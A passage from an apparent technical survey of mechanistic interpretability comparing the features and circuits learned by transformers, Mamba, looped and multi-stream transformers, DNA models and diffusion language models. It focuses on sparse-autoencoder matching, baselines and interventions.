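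Researchers know a toy model's features in advance, but for a trained network they usually have to substitute a dictionary, whose size they choose. The dictionary's other settings also affect the number of latents, as the earlier example of a circle of positions showed. A difference in latents per dimension between two architectures could therefore reflect the dictionaries more than the networks.

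The answer also depends on which part of the network is examined. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the classic toy-model analysis covers only a single bottleneck, and that a dictionary of activations doesn't describe how the whole network responds to its input. A model with little superposition in its MLP neurons might have more in its residual stream, or might spread relations between tokens over several attention heads (attention superposition).

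A fair comparison between a transformer and a state-space model would test the same list of features at comparable sites, with the same type of readout and the same allowed error. None of these experiments does this, so they can't show whether one architecture uses more superposition than the other.

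## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Two networks could use superposition to different degrees and still represent the same properties of their input. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. If it holds across architectures, much of what researchers have found in transformers should also apply to recurrent models.

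### Features, circuits and geometry

The hypothesis bundles together claims that can come apart. Feature universality means that the networks represent and use the same properties. Circuit universality means that they compute with those properties in the same steps. Geometric universality concerns the arrangement of the feature directions. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ in one network and $u_i$ in another, the geometry matches when

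$$w_i \cdot w_j = u_i \cdot u_j \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j,$$

so that a rotation or reflection could line up the two sets of directions.

Suppose one network stores three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, and another stores the same features as unit vectors at right angles in three dimensions. Their geometry differs because the dot products between features are $-\tfrac12$ in the first network and 0 in the second. Two networks could also have identical dot products but no features in common, if one arranged the days of the week in a circle and the other arranged the seven notes of a scale in the same way.

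Circuits can also differ while the features and their geometry agree. A standard example is addition on a clock face with $n$ hours. Networks trained on this task place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle $\theta_a$. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers then combine the numbers in one of two ways, depending on their attention. "Clock" networks, with ordinary attention, compute the point at angle $\theta_a + \theta_b$, which requires multiplication. "Pizza" networks, whose attention is uniform, just add the two vectors:

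$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b) = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

The direction of this sum gives the answer, but its length shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

This looked like a counterexample to circuit universality until Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the published networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and analysed each group as a whole. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the activations formed the disc that vector addition produces. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, needed four dimensions, and its activations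 formed a torus. They count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a projection of the torus, but one could equally say that the geometry depends on how the architecture combines its inputs.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. If only the weak form holds, even a complete explanation of one model might not carry over to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes an intermediate form, in which networks share features up to a rotation. It predicts that once a rotation has aligned two models, tools that work on activations, such as probes, will transfer between them better than tools that work on weights. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*,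 Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without first finding it, and tried it on transformers.

### Matching latents between Mamba and Pythia

The first feature-level comparison of Mamba and a transformer came from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*. They chose Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which are similar in size, use the same tokenizer and learned from the same collection of text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens and found the best-correlated Mamba latent for each Pythia latent:

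$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\left(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right).$$

The average was 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95. The average means little by itself, because two dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same model. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the matching in two easier cases.

| Pythia's latents matched with | What differs | Mean best correlation |
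|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | Dictionary training | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia model trained from another seed | Dictionary and model training | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | Dictionary training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Even with the model held fixed, the best matches average 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Retraining the model lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model.

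The comparison with Mamba had a small advantage because Mamba has twice as many layers. Each Pythia latent had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, compared with about 295,000 in the other Pythia model, and a larger search tends to find better matches. But Wang and colleagues also matched Mamba's latents to Pythia's, and report that this doesn't affect their conclusion. They got similar results with RWKV, another recurrent architecture.

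Matched latents tended to lie at the same relative depth. For example, a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity. The comparison paired Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba units that follow an activation function, and the two have quite different roles. This result doesn't conflict with the slight agreement de Varda and colleagues found between residual-stream axes in a set of models that included Mamba.

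### Seed instability as a ceiling

Dictionaries trained on the same model often contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They paired the latents one to one, first by encoder vector and then by atom, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so they weren't all noise.

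These numbers set a rough ceiling for comparisons between architectures. If only 42% of latents recur when the model is unchanged, a 40% match rate with Mamba would be almost as high as one could expect, and it wouldn't show that the two models share less than half of their features.

The ceiling also depends on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on activity, the type Wang and colleagues used, than with autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows an extreme effect of training. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, about 20% of latents matched between seeds after training on 200 million activations, but fewer than 0.01% matched after many passes over about 12,000 activations.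 A match rate therefore depends on how well the dictionaries were trained as well as on how similar the models are.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. The average rate was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their less frequent firing.

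The atoms of the unstable latents also occupied much the same subspace in every run. The autoencoders seem to cover the same region but divide it up differently, so two dictionaries can have similar geometry without sharing individual latents. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this kind of similarity between different language models, all of them transformers. They paired latents by how similarly they fire, then compared how the atoms were arranged in the two models. The arrangements were much more alike than with random pairings. But the researchers kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens and dropped pairs that responded to spaces or punctuation, which raised the scores.

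### Why the best matches are single-token latents

Most of the near-perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba were latents that fire on one particular token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens, and these latents can be computed from the identity of the current token alone. Every language model receives that information as input, whatever its architecture, so these matches are weak evidence that the two models process language in the same way.

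More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matched latents often responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation considerably. For instance, if two latents fire on exactly the same rare tokens, but their strengths are independent and uniform between zero and some maximum, their correlation is only about 0.75. Most latents whose best match was below 0.2 had no clear interpretation.

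Complexity also lowered the correlations between the two Pythia models, so Wang and colleagues subtract each latent's score in the seed comparison from its score with Mamba, which largely cancels the effect of complexity. For 90% of latents, the difference was between −0.22 and 0.14. The average loss was 0.02, but some latents match Mamba considerably worse than they match another Pythia model, and others match Mamba better.

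### Writing a token's information one position late

Wang and colleagues also compared the circuit behind induction. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter smiled" and later repeats "Harry". In a transformer, one head copies information about the first "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, another head finds that position and copies "Potter" from it.

They traced the corresponding steps in Mamba by replacing activations along chosen paths with activations from a text containing a different name. The recurrent state of layer 17 mattered most. The information entered that state at "smiled", the token after "Potter", where a short convolution that mixes each position with the three before it had combined "Harry" and "Potter". Both architectures link neighbouring tokens, store the link and retrieve it later, but Mamba stores it one position late. The comparison is qualitative,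 and nobody has explained the delay.

A few months earlier, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, had also found this delay in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with a third name mentioned earlier. Layer 39 stored each name one position late. The shift could have come from an earlier layer or from the convolution in layer 39. To find out which, they replaced the convolution's input from one relative position at a time, and the results suggested that the convolution caused the shift.

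In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures to recall values from a list of key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3". To find where a model stored the link between a key and its value, they corrupted the key and then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring the value's position recovered the answer in the attention model and in Based, an architecture that combines short convolutions with linear attention. In Mamba, restoring the input to the second layer helped only at the final query, as if the first layer had done the whole recall in one step.

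In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution linked each pair by moving the key's information to the token after the value. The largest Mamba model gave the right answer a probability of 90%, and the attention model gave it 100%, so models with scores this close can use different circuits.

The circuit a network learns depends on the task as well as the architecture. Mamba without its convolution failed to learn this task, but it learned a harder version in which a key and its value need not be neighbours. On that version, it linked the two at the value's position, as a transformer does.

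A delay of this kind could also cause researchers to miss matching features. If a latent fires on isolated tokens in one model and its counterpart fires one token later in another, their correlation at the same token positions is close to zero. Researchers comparing the inputs to Mamba's recurrent state with a transformer's activations should therefore also test small shifts in position.

### A case study in judging a match rate

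*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, from September 2026, reports that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align with a latent in Pythia. It compares the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens from Wikipedia. For each pair of latents, it divides the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one fires. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity $J$, is 1 for latents that always fire together and 0 for latents that never do.

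The study scored each of the 12,288 Mamba latents by its best match. The scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41, and the study counts anything above 0.35 as aligned. If two latents fire equally often and their score is $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their activations, which is 52% at the threshold and 58% for the best pair in the study. The study took its cut-offs from the observed range of scores, so "aligned" only means close to the top of that range.

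Whether a score of 0.38 is impressive depends on how often the latents fire. If two independent latents are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, both are active on $p^2$ and at least one on $2p - p^2$. Their expected similarity is

$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p} .$$

| Fraction of tokens on which each latent fires | Similarity by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 55% | 0.38 |

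A similarity of 0.38 would be strong evidence of a relationship between two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, but two unrelated latents that each fire on 55% of tokens would be expected to score that high by chance. The study doesn't report firing rates, and it counts even the faintest activity as firing, which raises the rates.

Unequal firing rates make high scores even easier to reach by chance. If the latents fire on fractions $p$ and $q$ of tokens, the similarity expected by chance is $J = pq/(p+q-pq)$, which grows with $q$ and equals $p$ when $q = 1$. A single Pythia latent that is always active would therefore have a similarity of 0.38 with every Mamba latent that fires on 38% of tokens. One way to check for this would be to count how many different Pythia latents appear among the best matches.

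The study's scores also fall in a suspiciously narrow range. All but three of the 12,288 lie between 0.35 and 0.41, whereas Wang and colleagues found correlations from near zero to near one, as one would expect from a mixture of simple, complex and meaningless latents. One of the three exceptions is a latent that fires on the "External links" headings of Wikipedia articles and scores 0.34. That score would be far above chance for such a rare latent, so the study may have classed one of its better matches as a divergence.

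The dictionaries also differed in size, with 32,768 latents for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. The study acknowledges that this gives each Mamba latent more candidate matches, which could inflate the scores, and says that future work should estimate a chance distribution from random pairs. One simple method would be to shift one model's activations by several thousand tokens and repeat the matching, which preserves the firing rates but breaks any real correspondence. Until someone estimates the chance distribution, the 99.98% figure is not evidence for or against universality.

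Comparing architectures using autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes can overstate or understate the difference between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdrew an earlier finding that 283 latents in Mamba and 170 in a transformer respond selectively to market conditions, because the autoencoders had different dimensions. With equal dimensions, the counts were 115 and 20, a larger relative gap.

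### Dictionaries that cover several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models at once, instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* for three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify images. At each training step, they encoded one model's activations and used the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of all three.

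More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents fired about equally often in all three models. Latents can fire equally often but on different image patches, so the researchers also measured how often all three models activated a latent on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Some latents fired only for DINOv2, including several for perspective lines and the tilt of a scene.

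This method favours shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct all three models lowers the loss more than one that is equally useful for a single model. Training will therefore tend to find common properties first. Only 23% to 38% of the latents had a reasonably close match in a dictionary trained on just one model. All three models are vision transformers, so the differences between them are more likely to come from training than from architecture.

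A crosscoder for two models has the same bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters it by dividing the latents into three groups: one that can reconstruct only model A, one that can reconstruct only model B, and one shared by both. On artificial data with known features, this version found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Every version learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, so stopping early would make two models look more alike than they are.

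They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 5% of the latents reserved for each model. One Qwen latent controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. Increasing it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and decreasing it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. Changing either latent's corresponding direction in the other model had almost no effect.

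Most of the exclusive latents did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones did not appear in every training run. The number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how different the models are, because the researchers set it in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that "exclusive" describes a representation rather than a concept. Llama may have learned the party's positions well without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Despite the paper's title, both pairs of models it compares are transformers, and political attitudes presumably come from the training data. Nobody appears to have used this method yet to compare a transformer with a recurrent model.

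### Steering and probing recurrent models

If architectures represent properties in similar ways, interpretability methods developed for transformers should also work on recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three such methods on Mamba and RWKV, and most worked.

One was steering, in which the experimenters add a difference of averages to the residual stream, as in the earlier French example. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. For several behaviours, it had little effect on either model. They also steered through the recurrent state. When they added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's state just before its reply, it wrote a story in French about a dog. Steering both the state and the residual stream had a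 slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. The predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

The third test used models fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained "Bob". Probes trained on easy questions with "Alice" still recovered the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that tools for locating circuits in transformers worked on Mamba after some adaptation.

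These results support using the same tools on recurrent models, but they are only indirect evidence of shared features. Steering and probing require a property that varies along some direction in the activations. Two models could both have such a direction for "French" but compute the property from different evidence and use it for different purposes.

### Whether the tools find only what the architectures share

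A sceptic could object that these comparisons were bound to find similarity. Pythia and Mamba both have a residual stream that starts with the current token and ends with a prediction of the next one. Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of dictionary to this stream in both models, and such a dictionary is designed to find properties that have a fixed direction and occur rarely. The architectures differ mainly in how they carry information between positions, and the comparison could miss some of that information. It could miss a fact held in Mamba's recurrent state until a later token retrieves it into the residual stream, and it would miss a relation between two tokens if a transformer represented it only in its attention.

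Defenders of universality can reply that the method detects differences, since its scores ranged widely and many latents had no good match. But the objection mainly concerns features missing from both dictionaries. Wang and colleagues concede that their dictionaries capture only some of the features, and that rare ones might differ more between models.

The residual stream is also a reasonable place to look, because every layer reads from it and the model computes its prediction from it. Information in the recurrent state can affect the output only by passing through the stream. This limits how much the models can differ in the information they eventually use, but not in how or how long they store it.

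Experiments that don't rely on dictionaries offer a better answer. The studies of induction traced information by intervening on it, and found both a shared algorithm and a difference in timing. Zeng and colleagues' transplant of a recurrent block between hybrid models is stronger evidence, because the receiving model could use what the donor block had computed. But the transplant needed fitted linear maps. Both it and the induction studies also involve retrieving an item from earlier in the text, a task that may have few different solutions.

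Comparing dictionaries for an untrained Mamba and an untrained Pythia could show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries for transformers with random weights still produced latents with plausible labels. If the dictionaries for the two untrained models also matched well, the tokens alone would explain part of the 0.74. Any additional similarity between the trained models would be better evidence that they had learned the same features, especially if it came from the complex latents and not from those that respond to a single token.

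## How to look for features in a new architecture

A dictionary can only reveal features at the site where researchers fit it and in the form its atoms allow. For an unfamiliar design, it makes sense to settle six things before interpreting any latents:

1. List every place where the network stores information between steps.
2. Work out which changes of coordinates leave its function unchanged.
3. Choose atoms with the shape of what the layers write.
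4. Decide which copies of a detector or direction count as one feature.
5. Fix the baselines.
6. Plan interventions that test whether the network uses what the dictionary finds.

Steps 1 to 4 settle the site, axes, shape and copies that any claim about a feature has to specify.

### A model with four streams and four passes

Suppose a language model has four parallel residual streams, each 1,024 numbers wide, and runs its six layers four times in a loop before it predicts a token. That makes 24 layer applications. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) calls these virtual layers.

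Real designs combine these ideas. *Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) describes trained models with four streams and a middle block that runs three times. One with 580 million parameters had a perplexity of 9.65, compared with 10.19 for an ordinary transformer with 991 million.

Let $X$ be the matrix whose four rows are the streams at one token position. If we treat each layer as a single function $F$, the update is

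$$X_{\text{new}} = H X + b\, F(X^\top a)^\top .$$

The four read weights in $a$ combine the streams into one input of 1,024 numbers. The four write weights in $b$ distribute the layer's output over the streams, and the 4-by-4 matrix $H$ mixes the streams with each other. The model computes $a$, $b$ and $H$ from the token's current state. In manifold-constrained hyper-connections, the design we follow here, the read and write weights are always positive, the entries of $H$ are never negative, and each row and column of $H$ sums to one.

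The streams store 4,096 numbers for each token. Attention also saves keys and values for later tokens to use, and the layers compute new ones on every pass. If a layer's keys and values have 1,024 entries each, the model saves another 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per token. These numbers can affect the output. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) traced one changed prediction in the looped model Huginn to small errors in the keys and values from the eighth pass. The errors grew about sevenfold on later passes. Some designs, such as Attention Residuals, reviewed in *Loopback Transformer* (2026), also keep the output of every block so that later blocks can attend to it.

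We can renumber the streams without changing the function if we renumber $a$, $b$ and $H$ to match, so the model has 24 equivalent versions. The constraints rule out most other mixtures. Rotating two streams by 45 degrees, for example, turns the read weights $(0.2, 0.8)$ into $(-0.42, 0.71)$, and a read weight can't be negative. The individual streams are therefore privileged, much as ReLU neurons are.

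We can still rotate the 1,024 coordinates within the streams, but only if we apply the same rotation to all four streams on every pass, because the layers read sums of the streams and use the same weights each time. We can therefore meaningfully compare a direction in one stream with the same direction in another.

Each layer writes the rank-one matrix $b\,F^\top$, which *Depth Memory* (2026) describes as storing the layer's output under a key. A suitable atom is an outer product $c\,d^\top$ with four stream weights and a direction of 1,024 numbers, like the atoms Young used for recurrent states. A dictionary of 16,384 such atoms has about 17 million numbers, compared with 67 million if every atom is a full 4-by-1,024 matrix. Mixing preserves the shape, because

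$$H(c\,d^\top) = (Hc)\,d^\top .$$

It changes a feature's stream weights but not its direction, so an atom with fixed stream weights may still be too rigid. The same direction could need several atoms.

Since directions are comparable across streams and passes, a better starting point is to fit one dictionary to the vectors from all 16 combinations of stream and pass. Each vector serves as a separate example, as each position does in a convolutional layer. Fitting a separate dictionary to each combination could produce 16 latents for French, one in each dictionary.

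Even if the direction for French stays the same across passes, its meaning may change, because shared weights don't guarantee that every pass does the same job. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured how each pass changed a recurrent model's state, and found that the cosine similarity between later changes and the first pass's change fell from 0.55 to 0.06 by the fourth pass. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a looped transformer to follow a path through a graph, and it advanced about one node per pass on some inputs and two on others. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) found that different passes of a looped mixture-of-experts model used different experts. Counting French as one feature is reasonable only if later computation treats it the same way on each pass.

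### What a dictionary for one stream on one pass would miss

Suppose a layer detects French on the second pass and writes the direction $d$ to the four streams with weights $(0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 0.2)$. On the third pass, $H$ swaps streams 1 and 3, which the constraints permit. The table shows how strongly each stream represents French and how much of it the next layer reads. After the last pass, the model averages the streams to make its prediction.

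| After pass | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Stream 3 | Stream 4 | Read weights | Amount read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 each | 0.50 |

A standard dictionary fitted to stream 3 after pass 2 would probably have a latent for French. This latent would barely activate after pass 3, even though the next layer reads the French feature as strongly as before. A dictionary for stream 1 after pass 2 might have no such latent, because leaving out a feature with a strength of 0.1 adds so little to the reconstruction error. A dictionary fitted after pass 1 would have no French feature to find.

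A strong latent doesn't guarantee that the next layer uses the feature, either. If the read weights had stayed at $(0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1)$ after pass 3, the layer would have read only 0.26 from the same state.

Adding up the streams solves part of the problem. The columns of $H$ add up to one, so mixing can't change the total:

$$\mathbf{1}^\top X_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{1}^\top X + \Big(\sum_s b_s\Big) F(X^\top a)^\top .$$

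The total behaves like an ordinary residual stream, and in the table it stays at 2.0 from pass 2 onwards. If a standard dictionary were fitted to the total, a feature that moved between streams would not appear to have been forgotten, but the dictionary couldn't show which layers can read the feature. This remedy depends on the exact design. In the Hyperloop models, $H$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so each stream decays separately and the total is not preserved.

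*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) points out that a standard activation recorder keeps only the last pass through the looped layers, without warning. A researcher could therefore believe that a dictionary describes layer 4 on every pass when it describes layer 4 only on the final pass.

### Baselines and interventions to choose in advance

Three baselines follow from earlier results: a dictionary whose atoms stay at their random starting directions, randomly rotated axes, and a second training run. In the four-stream model, a claim about a particular stream also requires a comparison with random mixtures of streams. Stream 3 in one training run may correspond to stream 1 in another, so researchers have to try all 24 ways of pairing the streams between runs. The best of 24 pairings will look better than chance even for unrelated models, so the random baseline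 should also use the best of 24 pairings.

Random axes can be too weak a baseline. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2's residual stream into subspaces and replaced the contents of one subspace at a time. They measured how concentrated the effects were, from 0 if they were spread evenly across subspaces to nearly 1 if they were confined to one. Groups of ordinary coordinates and groups of randomly rotated ones both scored 0.21. Groups of directions ordered by variance scored 0.32 or 0.38, depending on the order. Their method, which looks for subspaces where activations lie close to their nearest neighbours, scored 0.71.

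Researchers can also check the tool itself on a model where the correct answer is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a model with a known neuron basis, so researchers can test which methods recover it.

In a looped model, each intervention should specify the passes it covers. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) compared two versions of a shared block in a model that runs it four times. Using the better version on passes 2 to 4 achieved 97% of the possible gain on a set of 1,319 maths problems. Using it only on pass 1 corrected 39 wrong answers but made 38 correct ones wrong, so an experiment limited to that pass would have missed the effect.

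### Multi-stream transformers

Trained models may use their streams less evenly than the designers intended. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied small language models with four streams. After the early layers, the mixing matrices were close to the identity. One stream supplied most of the layers' input and received most of their output. A medium-sized model with most mixing matrices fixed to the identity performed about as well as the original (perplexity 25.9 against 26.2).

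To find features, they adapted the crosscoder, which can compare layers, to compare streams instead. A single set of latents reconstructs all four streams, and each latent has a separate vector for each stream. The sparse code stayed the same. They assigned each latent to the stream where its vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most latents belonged to the dominant stream, but in the earliest layers most belonged to a different one. A dictionary for a single stream would therefore work at some depths and fail at others.

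This assignment may exaggerate the imbalance, because a stream with larger activations needs longer vectors even if the other streams contain the same features in a weaker form. A dominant stream is also not inevitable in this architecture. The streams normally start as identical copies, and giving them slightly different scales reduced the dominance and improved perplexity.

In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues intervened on the streams of a 781-million-parameter model. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this undid. Streams 1 and 3 had similar activations, but restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. Similar activations are therefore not enough to treat streams as copies.

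For streams 0 and 2, the figures were 81% and 75%, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But the measure was KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the change when the change is small. If two streams contributed equally and in the same direction, restoring either would undo 75% of the damage, even if neither could replace the other.

### Looped transformers

Ouro, a family of looped models, runs its entire stack of 24 or 48 layers four times (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025)). Huginn repeats a core of only four layers, and feeds in the encoded prompt again on every pass. Wang and Reid examined both with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into words. For a layer $v$ and a later target layer $t$, it averages the effect of small changes over many texts,

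$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right],$$

and then applies the model's output matrix to $J_v h_v$.

The fitting procedure carried over unchanged, but Wang and Reid had to present each layer application to the software as a separate layer and add targets at the ends of individual passes. With only the usual target, the final layer, the lens returned punctuation throughout Ouro's first three passes.

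With suitable targets, the lens showed when a concept appeared. The prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" never mentions Italy. On Ouro's first pass, the lens found only words such as "boots" and "footwear", but "Italy" appeared from the second pass on. A dictionary trained on the first pass would therefore probably lack a latent for Italy.

The averaged maps could not carry "Italy" from the second pass to the third, although both passes represented it. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which makes the end of every pass predict a token. On their account, each pass converts what it has computed into a form suited to prediction, and the next pass computes the concept again. They had to intervene on all the remaining passes to change a concept in Ouro.

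In Huginn, a concept found on the second or third pass stayed readable through all 16 because the model kept recomputing it from the prompt, rather than storing it in the looping state. When Wang and Reid replaced the encoded prompt partway through with that of another question, the answer changed to match the new question in all 30 tests, and the old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn's re-supplied prompt therefore belongs on the list of stores, and a dictionary for the looping state alone would misrepresent the model's memory.

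Blayney and colleagues found that, over repeated passes, each layer's activations settled at a different fixed point in three of four looped models, including Huginn. In the fourth, Ouro, the activations kept drifting. For the three models that settled, a natural choice is to train one dictionary per layer on combined data from the later passes.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and found that attention heads kept their roles from pass to pass. In six of the models, 76% to 89% of generated tokens were already the top prediction after the first pass and remained so on later passes. Pooling all passes could therefore fill a dictionary's training set with near-duplicates and bias the dictionary towards whatever is settled early. Sampling each pass separately would make this visible.

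These studies used lenses, attention patterns and output predictions rather than trained sparse autoencoders. Their results help in choosing which site and pass to examine, but they don't show which latents a dictionary trained there would contain.

### DNA and diffusion models

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its collaborators released in 2025, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence and combines several kinds of convolution with attention. Researchers at Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle-to-late layers. They found latents for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for elements of protein structure and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The choice of where in the model to take the vectors and the sparse objective came directly from work on language models, but the labelling had to change because nobody can recognise a gene boundary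 by reading the raw letters. The researchers labelled the latents by comparing them with existing genome annotations.

DNA models may also learn duplicate features, because a gene can lie on either strand. Read from the opposite strand, a sequence is reversed and each letter is replaced by its partner, so GATTACA becomes TGTAATC. Unless the architecture builds in this symmetry, a standard dictionary could have separate latents for the two versions. An equivariant dictionary with tied atoms would be one way to find such pairs.

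Diffusion language models have no left-to-right order. They start with masked positions and fill them in over several denoising steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They kept the residual-stream site, sparse objective and dictionary size used for ordinary language models, but had to decide which positions to train on and when to intervene.

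One study trained separate dictionaries for masked and unmasked positions. What a latent can mean depends on which positions its dictionary was trained on. Every masked position starts with the same marker, so a latent for French there has to reflect the surrounding text or the word the model expects. At an unmasked position, it can also reflect the word already there.

The amount of masking also matters. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from evenly sampled noise levels so that the latents would work throughout denoising. This fits the suggestion in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant features in a diffusion model are those that stay predictive across many noise levels. But the network might also use some features only when most of the text is masked, and training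 on all noise levels together would give these less weight.

To steer the diffusion models, Wang and colleagues added a latent's atom at each of 30 denoising steps. In the deepest layer they tested, their combined score for the intended concept and fluency was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. The repeated interventions may account for some of the gap. Dream also began as a version of Qwen2.5, so it could have inherited its features from left-to-right training. LLaDA, trained from scratch, is better evidence that the method suits diffusion models.

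In some early layers, replacing the activations with the dictionary's imperfect reconstruction improved Dream's predictions. This result is harder to interpret, because the dictionary may have removed noise but also changed the computation it was supposed to describe.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Weight decomposition avoids choosing a site for a dictionary. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

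$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

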